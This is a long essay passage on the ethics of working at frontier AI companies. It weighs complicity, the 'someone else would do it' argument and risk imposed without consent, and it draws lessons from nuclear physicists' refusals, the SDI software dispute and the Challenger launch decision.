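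Glover seems right that integrity can't outweigh any number of lives. But Ruth's position differs from Jim's. Jim knows exactly what will happen if he refuses, he can do nothing else, and the nineteen people he would be abandoning are begging him to accept. Ruth can only guess who would replace her, and she has other useful work available. Williams himself warned that examples like Jim's arbitrarily cut off the alternatives.

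Parfit offers a way to reject the excuse that someone else would take the job while still caring about consequences. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference to whether he died, so by the replaceability argument neither shooter did wrong. Parfit holds that each acted wrongly because they killed him together. His reasoning is harder to apply to a company with many applicants, since even if 2,000 people refused to work there, the company might just hire the next 2,000.

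The philosopher Christopher Kutz avoids that difficulty in *Complicity* (2000) by looking at what people intend. Thousands of Allied airmen bombed Dresden in 1945, and the firestorm would have been much the same without any one of them. Kutz holds each airman accountable for what they did together because each intentionally played his part. Ruth intentionally plays her part in training a model, but she and her employer don't intend to kill anyone, so a critic has to say that the wrong she takes part in is risking people's lives.

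Complicity also comes in degrees. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin make it depend on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly a person helps, how much the help contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. By these criteria, a pretraining researcher who designs the next model and wants it finished before a rival's is more complicit than Ruth, who is more complicit than a cook in the company canteen. A safety researcher may know more about the danger than any of them but reject the aim of racing. Lepora and Goodin also think a person can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to help, all things considered, so on their view the safety researcher could admit her complicity and still be right to stay.

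### Risking the lives of people who haven't agreed

Ruth can't be complicit unless the company is doing something wrong. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that it is. He imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's then-upcoming decision about whether to release GPT-5. OpenAI's leaders didn't know the probability of disaster, they were risking eight billion lives instead of four, and unlike the driver, they hadn't asked the people whose lives were at risk.

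Häggström accepts that the benefits of AI are also much greater than five minutes saved. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would tolerate a 2 percent chance that AI development ends in extinction, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th release.

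He asks for democratic consent rather than consent from every person. Informed consent of the kind doctors seek from patients would give everyone a veto, and then nobody could carry out any project that affects many people. Democratic consent would require elections fought largely over AI risk and voters who understand it. Most technologies in history would have failed that standard, but few inventors have put the chance of their own product causing a disaster for civilisation as high as Amodei has.

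If an engineer's work is wrong partly because it imposes this risk on people without their consent, the fact that someone else would take the job does little to excuse it. The people who bear the risk haven't consented to it just because another engineer is willing to impose it.

### "Better us than them"

Many people at frontier developers say that others would build the technology anyway, and would build it worse. This is George's situation on the scale of a company. On this view, if dangerous AI is coming regardless, the most careful people should lead its development.

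80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously. A responsible company at the frontier could test its systems for danger and warn others, use early models for safety research, lobby for good laws, and set standards. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year. A company whose models were years behind would probably have had less influence.

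But every competitor can use the same argument. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but didn't trust DeepMind. People who distrusted OpenAI then started Anthropic and, later, xAI. The belief that someone more careful should build the technology helped to produce four companies racing to build it. Häggström compares the "someone else will" reasoning, combined with commercial incentives, to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by competing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

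The argument could still hold in some cases. One of the four companies may really be the most careful, and the world may be safer with it than without it. But its staff need evidence that would persuade an outsider, because staff at the other three could make the same claim. They also need to account for their company's effect on its rivals. If it releases a better model and its competitors speed up, its good intentions may not make up for the lost time.

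Working at a company can also change what a person believes about it, and some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against joining for this reason. A newcomer may change her mind because her colleagues have good arguments. But she may also drift towards the views of people she likes, while her salary and shares make leaving expensive. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of someone's views is unlikely, and no one seems to have measured how large the drift is. Industry staff in Field's survey were more sceptical, which could be a sign of drift, but people who are less worried may also be more willing to take industry jobs.

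### Should a careful person join?

After surveying people it considers experts, 80,000 Hours concluded that "it's complicated". It thinks most jobs at frontier developers speed up progress towards transformative AI, leaving everyone less time to make it safe, so its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress. It makes exceptions for jobs aimed directly at reducing risk, such as alignment research, protecting models from theft, and designing safety policies. The companies find these jobs hard to fill, so a good candidate is harder to replace. Their staff also have better models and more computing power than most outsiders.

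Safety work and capabilities work overlap. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training based on people's ratings of a model's answers, partly to make models behave as intended, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Capabilities jobs also differ in how much they speed progress. In its August 2024 update, 80,000 Hours suggested that scaling up models sped progress more than post-training did. Reasoning models have since made post-training a major source of new abilities, so engineers who work on it have less reason to think they contribute little to that progress.

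When engineers ask whether to join an AI developer, other people in the AI safety movement always say no, whatever the role. They argue that a developer will use safety research to improve its next model or to justify training it, and that confidentiality agreements may stop a researcher from taking her best ideas elsewhere. They doubt that a new recruit can influence a company that is trying to keep up with its most reckless competitor. Someone who joins in order to blow the whistle may never become senior enough to see alarming evidence, and she can probably do it only once. They would rather engineers worked for a government, an independent evaluator or a policy group.

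Defenders of joining an AI lab reply that outsiders' discoveries are useless unless someone inside can apply them. They add that one person needn't achieve much to justify the job. A safety researcher who lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points prevents 800,000 expected deaths.

Any speed-up she causes counts against that figure. Suppose again that a year of delay would lower the risk by one percentage point. Her 0.01-point reduction then equals the benefit of a little under four days of delay. If her work also makes models more useful and brings a dangerous system a week closer, she has done more harm than good. Nobody knows the size of either effect. People who expect ordinary machine learning research to solve alignment tend to think her contribution to safety is large, while those who think it can't work expect her mainly to speed up development.

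A blanket "no" requires every safety job at every developer to fail this test, which is hard to believe of jobs like stopping criminals or foreign spies from stealing a model. The case against capabilities work is much stronger. To justify her work, a capabilities researcher has to argue that her employer is unusually responsible, or that slowing down now would let computer chips accumulate and make later progress more sudden. Either claim could be true, but both are convenient for her to believe.

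80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people already working at AI companies that they have rare expertise and influence that may soon disappear. Its examples include Jade Leung, who led governance at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project. Both used what they had learned at OpenAI in their later work. But they are hand-picked successes, and many other people may have joined with similar plans and stayed for the money or the work.

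### Should others shame them?

Some critics think the debate is far too polite. They argue that if AI workers are gambling with everyone's children, the rest of us should condemn and ostracise them until they quit, as we would anyone else who threatened a child. They say a decade of friendly persuasion has failed, partly because many people who worry about AI are friends or housemates with the people building it. They also think vague complaints about "incentives" let well-paid individuals off too lightly.

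Stigma could weaken the replaceability argument by making replacements scarcer. If talented people were ashamed to work on frontier models, a company that lost Ruth would have to pay more for someone worse. Glover's spiral could then support the critics' case, since each refusal would make the next one easier.

Opponents of calling researchers evil worry that the charge may be mistaken and that making it could lose them the chance to change researchers' minds. Many of them are willing to call the *work* evil. Glover distinguishes between judging acts and judging people. A researcher can do something terrible without being a terrible person, and she is more likely to listen to someone who recognises this. At least one alignment researcher has said that comparisons with Nazi officials have made him less interested in talking to the people who make them.

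Neither side has good evidence about what stigma would do to AI development. Stigma would probably deter scrupulous engineers first, because they care most about whether their work is wrong. If a company could still fill their places, it might end up with more people like George's rival.

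## What did the nuclear physicists do, and what did it change?

Whether one refusal encourages others or just passes the job to someone worse is partly a question of fact, and nuclear physics has some of the best-documented cases. Between 1939 and the 1970s, physicists tried to keep a discovery secret, quit a weapons project, petitioned a president, advised against building a bomb and held private talks with scientists on the other side of the Cold War. AI researchers often compare themselves with these physicists. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, used to answer questions about dangerous research by paraphrasing J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos: when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. Hinton had stopped saying this by 2023, when he left Google and began warning about AI.

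### Keeping fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron striking an atom released two more neutrons, each could strike another atom, and the energy would grow explosively. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought the chain reaction wouldn't work and suspected Szilard of wanting to make money from it.

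After chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, Szilard took his case for secrecy to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant preparing in case the danger was real. People who disagree about AI risk often divide the same way.

By mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists had found that each split uranium atom released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction barely possible. That same week German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still believed in publishing, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the group's papers. Szilard's friends then cabled Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who discovered what first, but the journals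 would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and Niels Bohr agreed, though Bohr doubted it would work.

Joliot refused. His group believed in open science. They thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and they needed discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. A news report had also wrongly suggested that an American team had already announced the group's main result.

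Joliot's reasoning was partly a version of "someone else will do it", and it was mostly mistaken. According to Weart, the French believed that scientists everywhere were working on the same question, when only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment, and it was offering to wait. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

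Szilard went on withholding what he could, including his own paper on how a reactor might work. In 1940 Fermi and a graduate student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request. German scientists later measured carbon's neutron absorption wrongly, abandoned carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Without government involvement, Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuaded American journals in the summer of 1940 to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who decided what was safe to print.

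Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the German project also had far less money than the American one, so publication might not have been enough. Still, the physicists did keep useful knowledge from Nazi Germany. They could do this without anyone else's permission because they wrote the papers and edited the journals. Genetic engineers had similar control over their own experiments when they paused some of them in 1974.

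### Leaving Los Alamos

Szilard wanted secrecy partly so that the Allies could get the bomb first, and he drafted the letter in which Einstein urged President Roosevelt to begin work on it. Fear of a German bomb also brought Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, to Los Alamos. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up on its bomb. Rotblat asked to leave because, as he recalled in *Rotblat Account*, his whole purpose in being there had gone.

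Security officers produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He could easily refute it, but the officers still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. His cover story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he wanted to know why they stayed. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and they thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat regarded all these people as a minority with a social conscience. He thought most scientists were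 content to let others decide how to use their work.

Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. His departure had no visible effect on the bomb. It couldn't start the spiral of refusals that Glover hoped for, because his colleagues weren't allowed to know that he had refused. He achieved much more afterwards, when he moved into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life and proposed an oath for young scientists. But forty years later, Rotblat wasn't sure that he had learned enough. He wasn't an absolute pacifist and couldn't guarantee that he would act differently if a similar war came.

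### Asking the government not to use the bomb

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the bomb they had helped to build would be used. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that they felt a duty to speak because they were among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger, though they claimed no authority over national policy. They argued that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy the trust that countries would need to control nuclear weapons later. They proposed first demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

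The Franck Report predicted that, without an international agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after America revealed the atomic bomb. It estimated that other nations might take three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

James Franck, who chaired the group, took the report to Washington, where an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away. The government already had a scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, which concluded that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. So the physicists with the best access to the government advised against the demonstration that the Chicago group wanted.

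Szilard then organised a petition. Some colleagues thought protest would be useless. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he replied that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though protest would have endangered their lives and probably achieved nothing. American scientists, he added, risked only their superiors' displeasure. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, had 70 signatures, including Szilard's. It asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them.

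The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how the project's managers contained Szilard's petition. At Oak Ridge, where workers enriched uranium, the authorities stopped its circulation, saying it revealed that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures by telling him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, then held it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Most of the signatories did not work on weapons after the war, some because they couldn't get security clearance and others because they didn't want to.

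Neither document changed the decision to bomb Japan. Scientists from the same laboratories could speak publicly only after the war, when secrecy loosened. They then lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large say over atomic research, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. This was probably the clearest political success the bomb's builders had.

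### Advising against the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in a material such as deuterium. Adding more of the material makes a bigger explosion, with no natural limit. After the Soviet atomic test in 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisory committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it.

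The same report by the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended more atomic weapons for battlefield use and a study of how to produce more bomb material, so the committee wasn't asking for disarmament. But it thought a hydrogen bomb would devastate hundreds of square miles, far more than any military target required, so using one would mean exterminating civilians. Six members wanted America to promise unconditionally never to build it. They added that if the Soviets used one, America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

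Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that America invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. Even without inspectors, the pledge would be hard to break secretly, because a country would have to test the bomb and others could probably detect the test. A shared pledge was a better answer to "the Soviets will build it anyway" than a promise that bound only America.

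Truman never made the offer. He approved the bomb on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes his decision as virtually inevitable, given his own inclinations, the mood in Congress and the advice of his Secretary of State. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and other eminent scientists, including Teller and Lawrence, also opposed his scientific advisers. Robert Bacher, a former atomic energy commissioner, suggested that an open debate might have changed the decision. In a poll at the time, 73 percent supported building the bomb. By March, however, 68 percent wanted to seek international control first, so Fermi and Rabi's proposal might have been popular if voters had known about it.

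Some physicists then refused to work on the weapon. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told the laboratory in February that developing it was morally wrong, though he might change his mind if war broke out. The refusals caused trouble for a few months. The laboratory's director complained about the lack of enthusiasm among Oppenheimer, Bethe and the people they influenced, and he was trying to recruit particular physicists, such as Richard Feynman, who seemed certain to refuse. After the Korean War began in June, Bethe and other holdouts reluctantly agreed to help, though Bethe still hoped that the bomb would prove impossible.

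Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that Teller's original design for the hydrogen bomb would not work. In 1951 Teller and Ulam found a better one, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes this largely to his belief that a Soviet hydrogen bomb was now inevitable. Oppenheimer's own explanation, given at the 1954 hearings that cost him his security clearance, was that the new design was "technically sweet."

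Ulam later defended his part by saying that it was conceited to think a thing can't be done just because you won't do it. His own work fits that argument poorly, because he showed that the old design failed and then helped to find the one that worked. Without him, Teller might have been stuck for much longer.

### The Göttingen Eighteen

West German physicists got a better response from their government, partly because they were asking for less. In April 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer called tactical nuclear weapons just a further development of artillery and said the West German army should have them. A week later, eighteen leading nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, published a declaration. The English text in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto* says that a single "tactical" weapon could do about as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. It urges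 West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind, and says none of the signatories would help to make, test or use them.

The declaration was a public appeal and a pledge that bound its signatories. The pledge required little of them at first, because nobody had asked them to build a bomb. But the group had first written privately to Franz Josef Strauss, the defence minister, who berated them at a meeting and threatened them with the treason laws. Publishing the declaration worked better. Within five days Adenauer met a delegation, and his government announced that it would not produce nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask the physicists for help.

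West Germany had already renounced the production of nuclear weapons by treaty, so the Eighteen probably didn't change a decision. But they made that promise harder to abandon. They failed to keep nuclear weapons away from the army, which began training in 1958 to use missiles whose warheads remained under American control.

In *Protest of the physicists*, Lorenz (2011) concludes that the signatories were motivated by concerns about strategy and science policy as well as moral responsibility, and that signing made them all prominent. Their mixed motives don't make the pledge less credible, because a pledge that also serves the signatories' interests is easier to keep. West Germany had few experienced nuclear physicists, and the signatories trained the next generation, so their refusal would have been a serious obstacle to any bomb project.

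### Talking across the Cold War

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear war. Einstein signed it shortly before he died, and nine others, including Rotblat, also signed. Two years later, 22 participants met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, which gave its name to a long series of conferences.

Pugwash participants from both sides met in private and spoke for themselves, not their governments. The publisher of *Verifying START*, a chapter in a Pugwash collection, credits this arrangement with unusual candour and flexibility. When an official negotiator suggests an idea, the other side may treat it as a concession, but a physicist at Pugwash could suggest one, hear what was wrong with it and take an improved version home. Soviet scientists were less free because they needed their government's permission to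 attend, but that also meant some of them had access to their leaders.

Historians disagree about how much this achieved. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that scientists' networks had an important influence on Soviet arms control, while many observers consider their influence negligible. One way to judge is by the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The two sides had disagreed over how to detect underground tests, and in 1962 American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. The Soviet government took up the idea, but the two sides still couldn't agree on inspections, so the treaty left out underground tests, the subject of Pugwash's best-known contribution. The talks may have helped to keep negotiations going, but the Cuban Missile Crisis and public fear of fallout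 also pushed both leaders towards a limited ban.

Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still saw such defences as plainly good, because they would save lives. American scientists argued that the defences would only lead the other side to build more missiles. They made this case to Soviet colleagues in a smaller group that met after Pugwash conferences between 1961 and 1975. According to von Hippel (2025), this argument convinced the Soviet scientists, who then convinced their leaders.

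In America, suburban homeowners helped the scientists who opposed the army's missile defense system. The army planned to put the system's interceptors, which carried nuclear warheads, in the suburbs of big cities. When residents objected, Congress began to listen to the scientists, who had been saying that the system would be easy to defeat. President Nixon eventually gave up the system in exchange for limits on the Soviet one.

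*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sensibly estimates that if the talks had any effect, Soviet negotiators would not have proposed extensive limits without them, but ordinary bargaining might still have produced a similar treaty. Even on this modest estimate, the private talks, which took about ten years, affected policy more than Rotblat's resignation or Szilard's petition did.

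### Refusing to build a missile shield

The closest case from computing began in 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to protect America from nuclear missiles. Its computers would have to track thousands of objects and direct weapons at them within minutes. In 1985 the programme recruited David Parnas, a leading software engineer, to a panel on computing for battle management that paid $1,000 a day, but he resigned that June.

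Parnas, who had advised the US Navy for years and had no objection to military work, argued that nobody would ever be able to trust the software. Engineers make large programs reliable by using them under real conditions and fixing what goes wrong. This program would run under real conditions only once, in a nuclear war, against an enemy who would try to do things its designers had not expected. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) sets out his reasons in eight short essays. He later wrote that other experts privately agreed with him but thought the money would be good for research. The rest of the panel carried on, and reported in December that the computing was feasible if designers made the system less centralised.

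Meanwhile, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge not to seek or accept the programme's money. By May 1986 about 6,500 academics and graduate students had signed, including more than half the faculty of the country's 20 leading physics departments. But the programme had many more applicants than it could fund, and many signatories would never have wanted its money anyway.

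Neither Parnas nor the pledge stopped the programme, but both made it harder for officials to claim that scientists believed in the shield. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, came close to Parnas's view when it found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. The government wound down the original plan in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so Parnas probably doesn't deserve much of the credit.

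### Does the comparison with AI hold?

In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe draw lessons from the early nuclear age for governing AI. They conclude that radical proposals can win broad support when a technology is dangerous enough, that secrecy may do harm, and that technical experts can play a critical role if they are politically astute. The physicists' record fits this well. Franck's committee understood the coming arms race better than most politicians did, but it couldn't get past an aide.

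Other writers think the comparison is misleading. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a weapon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to stop the spread of AI is impractical, because the knowledge needed to build it is so widespread, and that the attempt would concentrate power in a few companies. These are good reasons not to copy nuclear treaties, but weaker reasons not to compare individual choices, since a person working on a general-purpose technology may still have to decide whether a particular project is too dangerous. But the position of an AI worker like Ruth differs from that of the physicists in several ways.

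Ruth works for a private company. In 1945 the government was the physicists' employer, their censor and the only authority they could appeal to, so Szilard's petition had to go through the people it criticised. Ruth can take her concerns to a regulator, a legislator or the press. Coxon could publish his reasons for leaving Anthropic, while Rotblat had to give a false account of his. But Truman could have cancelled the hydrogen bomb with one decision, whereas if Ruth persuaded her chief executive to stop, the other frontier developers could continue.

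Secrecy also works differently in AI. The physicists of 1939 had to invent a system for withholding results, whereas frontier developers already keep many of their methods secret to protect a commercial lead. A researcher who declines to publish a dangerous technique may be doing what her employer wants, and the employer can still use it. The public could not examine a hydrogen bomb but can try released AI models. Outsiders still depend on staff to tell them about models that a company uses only internally.

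The physicists had a much better excuse than Ruth has, because they believed they were racing Hitler. When that excuse stopped applying, Rotblat was almost alone in acting on the change. AI companies' rivals really are building the same technology, so an engineer may never learn that the race is over. Someone who plans to leave if things get bad enough would do better to decide beforehand what "bad enough" means. Bethe's experience suggests that she should also decide whether a war or an international crisis would change her mind.

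The biggest weakness in the comparison is probably the number of people who can do the work. In 1950 the head of Los Alamos could list the theorists he needed, and a few refusals made his job harder. Far more people can do frontier AI work or could learn to, so one ordinary engineer's resignation is unlikely to slow a company much. The missile-defence pledge shows that even thousands of signatures may not be enough if others will take the money. But some AI researchers may be as hard to replace as Ulam was, and a joint refusal by most of the people with a rare skill could resemble the one at Göttingen.

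AI researchers also agree less about the danger than the physicists did, and they disagree about whether their systems could cause a catastrophe at all. Oppenheimer's committee gave the hydrogen bomb only a better than even chance of working, but nobody doubted what it would do to a city. Parnas is therefore a more useful model for AI researchers than Rotblat. He argued that no one had a way to show the missile shield would work, so he didn't have to prove that it would fail. A safety researcher who can't tell whether a model will behave as well in the world as it does in tests can make the same argument without first settling the odds of extinction.

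## What happened when engineers warned of disaster and were overruled?

As an outside adviser, Parnas could resign and publish his reasons, but engineers inside a project usually have to make the same argument to managers who have a schedule to keep. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made rocket boosters, argued that nobody had shown the space shuttle Challenger could launch safely in freezing weather. Their argument prevailed at first, but then their own managers overruled them. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the decision almost hour by hour.

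### The O-ring evidence

Thiokol built each booster in segments. Every joint between them had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping, with the second as a backup. In a 1977 test, pressure bent the metal parts of the joint apart, though Thiokol had expected it to press them together. Leon Ray worked at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. He wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, then drafted two more memos for his branch chief to sign, one of them warning of a catastrophic failure. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

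On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring. A year later Marshall accepted that the backup might not seal once the joint had opened, so the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, but officials waived the requirement. As more rings came back damaged, Thiokol and NASA raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed in the laboratory.

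In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, found afterwards that gas had blown past two primary rings and turned the grease behind them jet black. Thiokol then tested how well squeezed rubber sprang back. At 100°F it stayed in contact with the metal, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't recovered after ten minutes. The joint had to seal in a fraction of a second. Boisjoly recalled in *Pre-Disaster Background* that Thiokol's engineering managers thought these results too sensitive to release, and that NASA didn't see them for months.

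An April flight then came back with a primary ring that had never sealed. The ring, in a different type of joint near the nozzle, had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and gas had begun to erode the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which meant someone had to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He waived the constraint for each of the next six flights and again for Challenger. The senior officials who approved launches didn't know the constraint existed.

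On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a full-time team to fix the joints but didn't ask Thiokol to stop the flights, because he still thought the seals were tolerable under conditions like those of earlier launches. Thiokol set up a team, but by October he was complaining that it had too few people and that each purchase needed six to eight approvals. That month he asked outside experts for help at a conference, but Marshall had ordered him not to say how urgent the problem was.

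### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall as low as 18°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, asked the engineers in Utah to recommend a minimum launch temperature, and said this should be an engineering decision. They had a few hours to prepare for a teleconference with NASA's managers in Alabama and Florida, which began at 8:45 p.m. Florida time.

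The engineers argued that cold, stiff rubber would move too slowly to seal the joint. Lund presented their recommendation not to launch until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest temperature at which any had flown. The engineers expected about 29°F in the morning. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, supported them.

NASA's managers attacked the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled, although he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy later explained that he had objected because Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and waiting for 53°F could mean waiting until April. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also come back with soot behind an O-ring. When the managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

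The engineers could have made a stronger case from flights that had already happened. The Commission's later table records signs of hot gas in the joints between segments after all four launches below 65°F, but after only three of about twenty warmer ones. The comparison is imperfect because all four cold launches came after NASA had changed a leak test in a way that made damage more likely. Even among the 15 flights after the change, the joints showed signs of hot gas on all four cold flights but only two of the eleven warm ones. The night before the launch, people argued about the damaged joints, but nobody seems to have counted the flights without damage.

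Kilminster asked for five minutes off the call, which turned into half an hour. In Utah, Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, went up to the executives and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Each man stopped when he saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, made the decision without the engineers, and Kilminster returned to the call to recommend a launch.

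Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. NASA normally made contractors prove that a flight was safe, but that evening Thiokol's staff found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. Nobody could have proved it, since five of the joints held, as the physicist and Commission member Richard Feynman pointed out. A frontier developer that releases a model unless its safety researchers can prove it dangerous puts them in the same position as Thiokol's engineers.

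### What more could they have done?

Before the teleconference ended, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to overrule him and felt he had done all he could. William Lucas, Marshall's director, later testified that he would have objected to the launch had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. Hardy gave similar testimony, but his claim is hard to accept because he had spent about two hours listening to those engineers argue against launching.

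The officials with the final say are more believable, because they hadn't heard the engineers' warning. Gene Thomas, the launch director, said they wouldn't have launched if they had known about the 53-degree limit. Mulloy spoke by phone that night to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters, but Mulloy didn't mention the O-rings.

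A phone call from Boisjoly to Aldrich might have saved the crew. But Boisjoly would have had to go around his managers and his company's main customer in the middle of the night, with evidence that both had just rejected. McDonald kept arguing in Florida after the decision, until NASA's managers told him the launch wasn't his concern.

McDonald also told the Commission about the teleconference, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Boisjoly read his July memo to the commissioners, and in *Post-Disaster Treatment* (2006) he describes the isolation and hostility he then met at work. His standing at Thiokol did not recover, and he left the company and lectured on engineering ethics. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its Prize for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Roger Boisjoly* (2006). Thiokol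 demoted McDonald, who had also told the truth about the teleconference, but after members of Congress objected, it promoted him and put him in charge of redesigning the joints.

### Did the managers gamble, or make a mistake?

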